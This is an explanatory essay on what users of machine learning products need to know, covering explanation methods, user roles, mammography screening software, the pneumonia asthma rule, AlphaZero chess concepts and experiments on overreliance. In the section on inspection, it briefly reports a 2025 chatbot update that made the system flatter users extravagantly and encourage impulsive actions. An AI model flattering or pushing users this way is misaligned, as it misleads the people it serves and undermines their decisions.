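# What End-Users Need to Know About a Machine Learning Component

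## What can be told about a model, and to whom

Many products now contain a machine learning component, a part that engineers trained on data instead of programming with explicit instructions. Examples include route planners on phones, the systems banks use to assess loan applications, and software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. People who rely on these products have an interest in knowing something about that component, but researchers disagree about what users should know.

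The trained part, or model, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To build one that reads X-rays, engineers collect X-rays of patients whose diagnosis doctors later established. A training program runs each image through the function, compares the result with the true diagnosis, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the function gives useful scores on new X-rays. Nobody wrote a rule about shadows or ragged edges, and nobody can find one by opening the file, because it holds only the numbers, often millions of them. Most current systems use a type of model called a neural network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of efforts to decipher these networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The builders can record and alter any value inside the network, which no neuroscientist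 can do with a brain, but they have trouble working out what the values mean because a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns.

Some learned models are readable. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, by Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, describes scoring systems short enough to memorise and cites evidence that simple models come close to the accuracy of complex ones on many tasks. But Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a critique of research on explanations, that nobody knows of a readable equivalent for large language models and many other modern systems.

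### A physician, a score and a biopsy

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a physician who must decide whether a patient should have a biopsy, which is invasive. The physician has the patient's chest X-ray and a risk score that a learning component computed from it. A biopsy would show whether the disease is present, but without one the physician may not find out whether the score was right. The physician may also have information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looks in the consulting room.

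A missed tumour keeps growing, and a needless biopsy puts a healthy person through an invasive test. Most biopsies in breast cancer screening find nothing malignant, according to *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), which presents a model for reading breast X-rays. So the physician has good reason to want more than the score, and the product's designers could add a good deal to it.

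| Kind of information | What the physician might see |
|---|---|
| The output alone | A risk score of 8 out of 10 |
| A confidence figure | A range around the score, wide if the model is unsure about this image |
| The track record | How many past patients with this score had the disease, and on which kinds of case the model failed |
| Known limits | A warning that the makers never tested the model on children |
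| The data used | The number and origin of the X-rays in the training set |
| The reasons for this output | The patch of the image that raised the score most |
| The internal mechanism | An account of the computations that turn pixels into a score |
| Evidence about the case itself | An older X-ray on which the same shadow was half the size |
| What would change the result | A statement that without the shadow the score would fall to 3 |

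Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast), provides real examples for several rows of the table. It scores each examination from 1 to 10 and highlights suspicious regions. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) ran it alongside the usual two radiologists on the mammograms of 15,356 women in Germany. Together, the radiologists and the software found 115 breast cancers. The software gave 102 of these its top score, while the average radiologist caught 88.

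That is a strong track record, but it describes how the software scored women who had cancer, and a physician needs to know how likely cancer is given a score. The software gave 1,223 women a 10, and about one in twelve of them had cancer. A physician who took "10 out of 10" to mean near certainty would be badly wrong, because the score ranks cases by risk and is not a probability. Nobody could tell this from the output alone.

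Some limits are more useful to a physician than others. Four of the thirteen cancers that the software missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type, but the physician cannot act on that before the biopsy because identifying the type requires a tissue test. Lehnen and colleagues also sorted cancers by their appearance on the image. The software flagged 33 of the 36 that distorted the surrounding tissue and 29 of the 35 that showed only as a dense patch. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a limit of this kind would be useful because the physician can see a dense patch. Version 1.7 was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, and the detailed training data are proprietary.

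In the lower rows of the table, facts about the model are easy to confuse with facts about the patient. A highlighted patch is a fact about the model, even when the model is wrong, while the older X-ray is a fact about the patient and would matter without a model. Statements about what would change the result are also about the model. Zhou and Danks (2020) point out in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* that changing a symptom in the input may change a system's diagnosis, though removing the symptom would not cure the disease. Accounts of the internal mechanism are the hardest to supply. Researchers test them by altering values inside the network and observing the output, and outsiders to a commercial product often lack the access to do that.

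Regulators have drawn up a similar list. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the US FDA issued jointly with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2024, recommends telling people about a device's purpose, performance, training and testing data, known failure modes and the confidence intervals of its outputs. It also recommends giving the model's "logic", meaning how it reached an output, but only where this information is available and easy to understand.

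### Who is asking

Different rows are useful to different people. Builders design, train and maintain the component. Auditors examine it, perhaps for a regulator or a court. An end-user works with the product to get a task done, as the physician does. An affected person is someone the system helps make a decision about, such as the patient, or a loan applicant who never sees the bank's software.

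In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) divide the same population into six roles. They split end-users into operators, who give the system its inputs and receive its outputs, and executors, who make the decision. In a bank these can be different people, as when a clerk passes on a result under rules that senior staff set. They also distinguish people affected by a decision from people whose personal data was used in training, who may not know this. Each role has its own needs. An auditor examining an old decision, for instance, needs the explanation as it stood at the time, so the system must either store its explanations or reproduce them exactly.

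Zhou and Danks sort people into three groups by their goals rather than their jobs. Engineers want to change the system, so they need to know the causal process inside it. Users want to achieve something with the system, so they need to know what it does and under which conditions it does it acceptably. Affected people can at most change the input, so they need to know which differences in the input would have changed the result. For example, someone whom a face recognition system has identified would want to know whether her appearance, the lighting or the camera was responsible. Anyone who wants to understand the system's inner workings counts as an engineer in this scheme, even a physician.

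One person can therefore hold more than one role, as in the biopsy example. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when software advises a doctor. The doctor makes a recommendation and answers for it, but the patient usually has the final say over treatment, and so both decides and is affected. A driver following a route planner holds three of the six roles, as the operator, the executor and the person affected by the choice of route, for example by getting stuck in traffic.

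*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects that such labels hide too much. Doctors and patients may both count as "end users", but the doctor has to reconcile the score with clinical expectations and justify a recommendation, while the patient needs enough confidence to accept it and may want to explain the decision to relatives. People's needs also change as they get used to a tool. The objection is fair, but roles are still useful, if only as a first guess at what someone is trying to do.

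### Explanations of one answer and of the whole model

An explanation is information offered to show why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish it from interpretation, which is the understanding a person gains from an explanation. The distinction matters because a designer can provide an explanation without producing that understanding.

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treat explanations as answers to users' questions. They prepared nine kinds of questions for interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Six concern the model's behaviour: how it works overall, why it gave this result, why it didn't give another, what would happen if the input changed, what it would take to get a different result, and how much could change without altering the result. The other three concern the model's training data, output and performance.

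An end-user who asks "Why this result?" needs a local explanation, which accounts for one output, while one who asks "How does it work overall?" needs a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour across cases. For the physician, a local explanation might be that the shadow in the left lung raised this patient's score, and a global one might be that large shadows with irregular edges generally raise scores. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach give an example in which the global fact was the useful one. A system for evaluating teachers rated one teacher very differently from one year to the next. It relied only on students' test scores, and school administrators who knew this could have trusted it less.

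Feature highlights are the most familiar local explanation. Features are the pieces of input from which a model computes its output, such as pixels in an image or age and blood pressure in a patient's record. Highlights mark the ones that counted most. For images, one version is the saliency map. If the model gives an image x the score f(x), a program computes the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ for each pixel i, the rate at which the score changes with that pixel, and colours the pixels with the largest values. LIME and SHAP are two other common methods. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained and presents the formula's weights. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features by a rule from game theory.

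A saliency map applies to only one input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) warned that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. The map also marks a location without showing what about that location mattered. Barnett and colleagues compare this to highlighting a vase in a photograph, which supports the claim that there is a vase but doesn't help decide whether it is Roman or Asian. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that in the clinic, a map may correctly mark a lesion the radiologist had already found and add nothing to the diagnosis or the choice of what to do next.

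Example-based explanations show similar past cases. A program takes the values a new X-ray produces inside the network and looks up the earlier X-rays with the closest values. Guo and colleagues consider two variants, the nearest case with the same prediction and the nearest with a different one.

Barnett and colleagues' program classifies the edge of a breast mass, which may be spiky, blurred or sharply defined, by comparing patches of the new image with stored examples of each type. It measures the distance d between the network's representations of a patch and an example, then converts it into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small constant, so that close matches count heavily and distant ones hardly at all. The program uses these similarities to determine the type of edge, and from that it estimates the likelihood of cancer. A radiologist who sees the patch beside its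 stored counterpart can judge the resemblance and overrule the program. Because the comparison is part of the computation, the design aims to give a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what produced the output. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP explain the output afterwards, and their explanations may not match what the model did.

### The question and four answers to it

Much of this work is called interpretability, a word with no agreed meaning. Lipton found that researchers used it for several distinct ideas, including models whose workings a person can follow and explanations added afterwards. Usage is still unsettled ten years later. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the two interchangeably. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explaining models, all from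 three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The language model classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as containing a formal definition of what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The same researchers surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods, and the respondents named 40 different methods.

Someone who calls for "interpretable AI" may therefore mean almost any of the later rows of the table. It is clearer to ask which kinds of information an end-user should get, given that the physician has a few minutes and other patients waiting. Researchers have defended four answers.

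One position is that users need explanations, because no test can cover everything people want from a system and an explanation can expose a fault the tests missed. Another is that people at work want to get the task done, and will rarely stop to learn how a tool works if it gives them a good result. A third is that users need to know how well the model works and when to doubt it, but can leave how it works to the engineers. A fourth is that users and affected people need grounds to check or contest an answer.

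## The view that explanations reveal what testing misses

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out the case for giving users explanations step by step in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, starting from a limit on testing.

Developers train and test a model against a formal goal, such as the share of correct diagnoses. Its users have further goals that no formula fully captures. Nobody can list every test that would establish that a partly self-driving car is safe, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Tests cover only what someone thought to write down, so a model can pass them all and still fail at something people care about. But if the system can present its reasoning in terms a person understands, that person can judge whether the reasoning is sound, even on points that no test covered.

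Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term "incompleteness" for the gap between the formal goal and what people want, and they distinguish it from measurable uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be off, but engineers can calculate how far off and allow for the error. The cancer rate among women with the mammogram software's top score, about one in twelve, is uncertain in this way. For 1,223 women, the usual formula for sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, and a study four times as large would halve that. But if some of those cancers would never have harmed anyone, and the study counted each one as a success, a larger study would reduce the sampling error and still measure the wrong thing.

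Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which incompleteness arises.

| Situation | What nobody can fully specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | What counts as knowledge | A researcher wants to know what governs the formation of galaxies |
| Safety | Every situation in which the system could fail | A car meets a combination of conditions that no one tested |
| Ethics | What fairness requires | A lender protects the groups it has listed and misses a bias it never considered |
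| Mismatched objectives | The real aim, for which the model pursues a substitute | A clinical system aims to control cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment |
| Trade-offs | How much of one goal to give up for another | More privacy may mean worse predictions |

Doshi-Velez and Kim also name two exceptions. Nobody needs an explanation if a bad result has no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The last example shows they accept that a long record of good performance can replace an explanation even when an error can kill people, though they don't say how long the record must be.

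The kind of explanation people need may depend on how incomplete the problem is. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate this with a range of questions about self-driving cars. One end of the range is general curiosity about how such cars make decisions. The other end is a fixed list of dangerous cases, such as the sets of sensor readings that would make the car leave the road by 10 centimetres. In the middle, someone wants to check a general property, such as safe driving in cities, without a full list of situations or criteria. An engineer with a fixed list can run the cases and look at the results. The incompleteness argument is strongest for the general property, because the engineer doesn't know which cases to run.

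Lipton had made a similar argument in 2016. The usual measures of a model's performance need only its predictions and the true answers, so if people also ask for an interpretation, Lipton reasoned, they must want something those measures leave out. Lipton attributed this to a mismatch between the training objective, which is to predict well on test data, and the real consequences of using the model. A hiring program, for example, should find productive staff and act ethically and legally, but developers usually can't optimise for ethics or legality directly.

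The mismatch can also develop after testing, because the world changes, sometimes in response to the model. In Lipton's example, borrowers can improve one ingredient of their credit score by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them no better able to repay. Test results that were accurate when the lender ran the test may therefore no longer be accurate a year later.

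These arguments give someone a reason to examine a model's reasoning, but they don't show that the end-user should do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim have in mind safety engineers, scientists and hospital ethicists, among others, and expect these people's needs to differ. Someone at a bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while someone looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on one. Whether end-users need explanations therefore depends on whether the goal is, for example, curiosity or safety.

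### Who is curious

Scientists are the clearest case of people who want to understand a model for its own sake. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, contrast them with engineers who build image classifiers and celebrate a network for its accuracy. A physicist with an equally accurate network still wants to know why a column buckles under load. A physician may be curious in the same way about disease, and a passenger may wonder how a self-driving car makes its choices, but neither needs the answer for the task at hand.

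A study of chess suggests that experts can learn from the inside of a model. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and teach them to grandmasters.

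AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and others it rejected, and recorded the values inside the network at each position. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ holds the network's values along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the values along a rejected one. A v that meets this condition represents something the preferred plan has more of, and the researchers called it a concept. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

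Most of these concepts were useless for teaching. The researchers tested each one on an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from games between humans.

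Four of the world's best grandmasters took part in the human test. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. Three players' scores out of 12 rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth player went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's continuations and 47% afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

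In one puzzle AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which weakened the opponent's king enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move and missed the plan. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for that concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

With four players and about a dozen puzzles each, these results are only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The scoring may also have missed some learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

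Even if the gains are real, the grandmasters learned about chess, not about when to distrust AlphaZero, and they had time to analyse each position in depth. A radiologist might benefit from a similar course on images that a model reads better than people do, but it would belong in training rather than in the few minutes available for a patient.

Researchers disagree about how far curiosity should guide this kind of work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post, Neel Nanda and colleagues urged researchers to tie their projects to measurable tasks. They accepted curiosity-driven projects if the researchers eventually validate the findings on such a task. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave as reasons that researchers fool themselves easily and that a true finding may still be useless. One reader replied that major discoveries are nearly impossible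 to plan this way, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their work would change the world.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers Nanda with the example of Galileo, who pointed a telescope at the sky when its practical use was spotting ships. A commenter objected that Galileo was pursuing a serious scientific question, not idle curiosity, and Bau agreed and revised the text. Bau thinks the most important interpretability work is research that expands human insight, and recommends the chess study as an example.

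Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, praise the same study for a different reason. They propose judging research on models by whether its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and they ask how precisely a study specifies the action and how well it tests the results. The chess study does well on both counts because Schut and colleagues specified what to teach and measured whether the grandmasters learned it. Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau, since they want usefulness as a yardstick but don't require every project to be useful immediately. However, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post criticising Nanda's approach, argues that if a field judges work by both understanding and measured results, the results crowd out the understanding. The same could happen under Orgad and colleagues' yardstick,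 since they expect new methods to beat ordinary ones.

This is mainly a dispute about what researchers should study. Bau's concern also applies to everyone else, because people who rely on AI may stop understanding the world for themselves. But the remedy would be to teach them medicine or chess with the model's help, which is different from attaching an explanation to each output.

### The asthma rule

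*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a much-cited example of the safety goal. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network ranked a patient who died above one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. Another method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

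The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, because people with asthma are at much higher risk if they don't get hospital care.

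Ordinary testing could not have exposed the problem. The patients in the test set had received the same intensive care, so a model that scored asthmatics as low-risk became more accurate by doing so. The models estimated

P(death | features, usual care),

while a doctor deciding whom to admit needed

P(death | features, treatment at home).

This is a mismatched objective of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, and testing on more patients would not have corrected it. Lipton adds that using such a model to decide treatment would have undermined its predictions, because asthmatics would have received less of the care that kept them alive.

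The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew of ways to repair the networks, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but rejected them because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone with access to the model could see and change.

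Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project with a newer kind of readable model. It computes a patient's risk as a sum,

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a baseline and each term depends on one feature or a pair of features, so that a person can inspect each term as a graph. The dataset covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each. The new model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it contained the asthma pattern again. Its graphs also showed two similar patterns that the earlier project had not recognised: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone edited the terms.

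So inspection revealed faults that testing had missed, in the 1990s and again in 2015. Both times, researchers who were developing or evaluating models did the inspecting, before any patient's treatment depended on the result. Caruana and colleagues don't say who first noticed the asthma rule.

A clinician at the bedside would have found the asthma problem much harder to notice. A clinician who saw only a low score for a patient with asthma could have attributed it to the patient's age or normal blood pressure. A local explanation that included "asthma: lowers risk" could have alerted the clinician, since most physicians would find it odd. But a display might well leave that line out. For another model, of hospital readmission within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues show the six terms that raise each patient's risk the most. A similar display for the pneumonia model would have left out asthma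 because asthma lowered the score.

Less obvious patterns would be even harder to recognise. A surprising association isn't always an error. Lipton notes that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. A busy physician who read that a history of chest pain lowers risk could easily think of an innocent reason for it. A clinician who recognised the fault could disregard the score for that patient, but only someone with access to the model could correct it for everyone else.

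### Whether inspection is the user's job

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. They can often achieve these goals without interpreting the model, so on this view people who call for interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. For example, a lender worried about discrimination could compare how often the model wrongly refuses applicants from different groups, which requires only the model's decisions and evidence of who would have repaid.

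Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that once researchers had defined fairness and privacy formally, rigorous work on both flourished without interpretability. But a formal definition protects only against harms that someone has thought of. Their example is software that represents words as numbers. It picked up gender bias from its training text, which nobody had intended and people noticed only afterwards. The asthma fault was similar. Anyone could have compared the scores of patients with and without asthma, but they first needed a reason to suspect asthma, and the readable rule provided one.

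Krishnan's critique doesn't specify who should inspect the model. The pneumonia case is a reason to give the job to builders and auditors, who have the time, training and model access to do it. If they remove a fault, users don't have to catch it again with each patient. Orgad and colleagues divide the work similarly. They suggest that developers need analyses of the training data and methods for changing the model's behaviour, and that auditors need summaries of the whole system. For end-users, they propose a high-level rationale in everyday terms to help them decide whether to trust or override an output.

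The main reply is that some failures appear only in use. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, cites an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter people extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it after release. The episode is evidence that users find faults that builders miss. It is weaker evidence that users should be given explanations, because they could recognise the flattery by reading it.

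A wrong risk score, by contrast, looks like any other score. Suppose a hospital runs short of intensive care beds and stops admitting asthmatics to them. Its physicians would know this before anyone who maintained the model, and if they could see that the model counts asthma as protective, they would have reason to distrust its scores. The case for explanations as a safety check by end-users is strongest in situations like this, where the output looks normal and the user knows something the builders don't.

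Researchers would have to test users to find out whether they can do this job. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend experiments in which real users perform the real task, with explanations judged by results such as whether people identify more errors. For the pneumonia model, researchers would give physicians realistic cases and the time they normally have. Some scores would come from a model with a fault like the asthma rule, but the physicians shouldn't know which fault to look for. One group would see the scores alone, another would see the scores with the model's track record and known limits, and a third would see the scores with explanations.

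The explanations would pass if physicians who saw them rejected more of the faulty scores without rejecting more of the sound ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim would add a comparison with explanations written by people, to show how much a good explanation could achieve. Orgad and colleagues would check that users understand the explanations and that the explanations stay stable when the input barely changes. They point to earlier research in which explanations did not reliably improve people's performance, so a good result on one task would need repeating on others. The faults should include some as hard to notice as the chest pain pattern, because a physician who catches only the asthma rule may be relying on knowledge that a builder could have got by asking a physician before release.

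## The view that people at work want the task done, not the model explained

An experiment like that would show what physicians can do with an explanation they have read, but not whether they would read one on an ordinary working day, with a full waiting room and nobody observing them. Research on how people use computers that predates today's learning components gives reasons to expect that they often wouldn't.

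John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, then at IBM, set out the basic idea in *Paradox of the Active User* (1987), drawing on studies of office workers learning to use word processors. New users tended to skip the manual and start on a real letter, which often got them into trouble. Experienced users settled on a few methods that worked, and their skill levelled off well below what the software allowed.

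Carroll and Rosson attributed much of this to production bias, users' preference for getting work done now over learning how their tool works. The preference is reasonable in the moment. Suppose a secretary has to put the same heading on 30 pages. Typing it takes five minutes, and learning the command that does it automatically would take twenty. If the letter is due at noon, typing is the right choice. But if the same job comes up every week, the secretary would make up the time spent learning within a month, and never learning the command wastes about four hours over the year.

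A second bias makes this worse. People interpret a new tool through one they already know, so the secretary treats the word processor as a typewriter. That helps at first, but it hides the features a typewriter lacks. People who are already too busy to look for a better method then don't suspect that one exists.

Carroll and Rosson called the conflict between getting work done and learning the tool a true paradox because better design cannot simply remove it. The wish to produce something, such as a letter, is also what gets people to learn software, since it gives them a goal and a reward. A compulsory course before the first letter would take away that motive. Designers can soften the conflict, for instance by letting people learn through real tasks, but they can't expect users to be as eager to study the tool as they are to work.

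Like the secretary, a physician who reads the explanation attached to a risk score spends time on it now, but most of the benefit, if there is any, comes with a later patient.

### What researchers learned from expert systems

The idea was tried early on expert systems, advisory programs whose rules people wrote by hand. One of the first, MYCIN, advised doctors on bacterial infections in the 1970s. A doctor could ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program displayed the rules it had used. Later builders assumed that every such system needed to explain itself. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996), Dhaliwal and Benbasat objected that this belief had no theoretical basis. The belief had led to a lot of research on how to generate explanations but little on why a user would open one.

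*An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (Dhaliwal, 1993) tested what affects people's use of explanations. Eighty novices and experts used an expert system to analyse a company's finances. Expertise affected which kinds of explanation they opened, but not the proportion. Agreement with the system mattered more, and people opened the fewest explanations when they agreed with it almost completely or hardly at all. Someone who agrees has no obvious reason to look, and someone who finds the advice hopeless may no longer care how the program reached it. A user who shares the system's mistake will agree with it, and so may not open the explanation that could expose the mistake.

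In a 1999 review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat concluded that explanations matter to users when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, and when they lack specific knowledge they need for their part of the work. Even then, users won't consult an explanation if getting it takes "too much" effort. Gregor and Benbasat recommended keeping explanations specific to the case at hand and either showing them automatically, where this doesn't get in the way, or putting them behind a link.

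Two experiments support parts of this account. Mao, in *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995), gave 26 professionals and 29 accounting students one of two systems containing the same information, only one of which let users click through to the background knowledge behind a recommendation. Both novices and experts with that system requested more of this material, and the group's decisions were more accurate. Gregor, in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, studied 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. They consulted explanations more when they had to contribute to the solution, as production bias predicts, because the explanations were then part of getting the job done. Those who consulted more explanations also solved problems better, although more careful users may do both.

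These results may overstate how much people would use explanations of learned models. An expert system's rules came from human experts, so a user who read a rule about debt ratios learned some finance. A physician who reads which pixels raised a score learns much less about medicine. If these explanations take the same effort to read but offer less benefit, people will probably consult them even less.

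### When checking is worth the effort

By about 2020, experiments had repeatedly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, which is accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Researchers often blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people choose, perhaps without being aware of it, between accepting the output, which takes almost no effort, and engaging with the task by working out the answer or checking the explanation. They take whichever option seems more worthwhile. Few people would send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, for example, because a mistake could have serious consequences.

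Vasconcelos and colleagues state the model in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let p be the user's estimate of the chance that the output is right, q the chance of being right after checking, B the value of a right answer to the user, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as B. Accepting the output is worth pB and checking is worth qB − c, so the user checks when

(q − p)B > c.

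The left side is what the user expects to gain by checking. Without an explanation, the cost is c_task, the effort of working out the answer alone. With one, the user can pay c_expl instead, the effort of reading the explanation and judging it. If both ways of checking are equally reliable, an explanation turns someone who would have accepted the output into someone who checks it only when

c_expl < (q − p)B < c_task.

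The second inequality fails on an easy task, because the user would have worked out the answer anyway. The first fails when the explanation takes too much work to follow, and the user then accepts the output with or without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had mostly used tasks where checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, users might answer a question about a passage with the help of an explanation that took about as long to read as the passage.

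They tested this using mazes with four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In a pilot, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so following the AI blindly offered no advantage. In some conditions the screen also highlighted the AI's path, which crossed a wall if the suggestion was wrong. Five studies with 731 people recruited online varied the costs and benefits. The second and third reused participants from earlier studies for comparison, so the table counts only new participants.

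| What the researchers varied | New participants | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the maze, with and without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 |
| The form of the explanation: a highlighted path or a list of directions ("left, up, right") | 170 | People overrelied more with the list, which was no better than having no explanation |
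| How obvious an error was: the path stopped at the wall or turned blue beyond it | 31 | Nobody who saw the blue path accepted a wrong answer |
| The bonus for each correct maze: 1 cent or 50 cents | 114 | People overrelied less with the larger bonus |
| The pay that people would give up to have an explanation | 76 | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path than for a list |

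The results fit the inequalities well. In the largest mazes, where the path was most useful, people who saw it were also more accurate overall. In the bonus study, if participants expected the AI to be right 80% of the time and could be certain after checking, then checking was worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze with the high bonus and 0.2 cents with the low one. At the studies' standard pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal 30 seconds of work and about half a second. B must have included more than money, though, because the first study paid no bonus and the path still led people to reject wrong answers. A few participants also said they enjoyed the mazes.

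The last study measured how much participants valued explanations by giving them a series of choices. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits, starting at 50, for doing it with an explanation. The offer was supposed to adjust until the two options seemed equally good. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for the path in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more for the path than for the list. The exact figures need some caution because the published formula adjusts the offer oddly. If someone chose the explanation twice in a row, the offer would fall to 25 and then rise to 37.5.

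A larger limitation is that the highlighted path was an unusually good explanation. If it reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, and the user can see this without knowing anything about the AI. A highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were perfect, that highlights on images are incomplete, and that nothing serious depended on the maze. Their results are good evidence that effort affects whether people check, but weaker evidence that the explanations available in medicine would reduce the effort enough for people to do so.

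Leaving out part of an explanation may also get people to think, as making it easier can. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a later paper, reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two studies, one on finding shortest paths and the other on correcting text. Partial explanations leave some of the work to the user, so they may be harder to accept without thought.

### Use, feeling and understanding

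People sometimes avoid information that takes no effort to read, and effort and reward don't explain why. The psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2020 that people decide whether they want to know something by considering whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. Each consideration can count for or against knowing, or make no difference. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies this framework to AI.

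An explanation of a risk score is useful to a physician if it could change the decision about the biopsy. It may also be unwelcome, for instance if it raises doubts about a patient the physician has already sent home, or interesting because it connects with something the physician knows about tumours. Production bias mainly concerns usefulness. Interest helps explain why a physician might read about the model in the evening, and the wish to avoid unwelcome information helps explain why one might never open the page on its limitations.

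People also misjudge all three. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe someone who keeps asking a forecasting program why it predicts a bad outcome. The person believes that understanding the reasons will make it possible to prevent the outcome, but it depends on things outside their control. Other users seek too little information. One skips the section on limitations in a financial planning assistant because reading it would make them anxious. Another feels sure of how an assistant works after using it for weeks, and so has no idea what went wrong when it does something unexpected.

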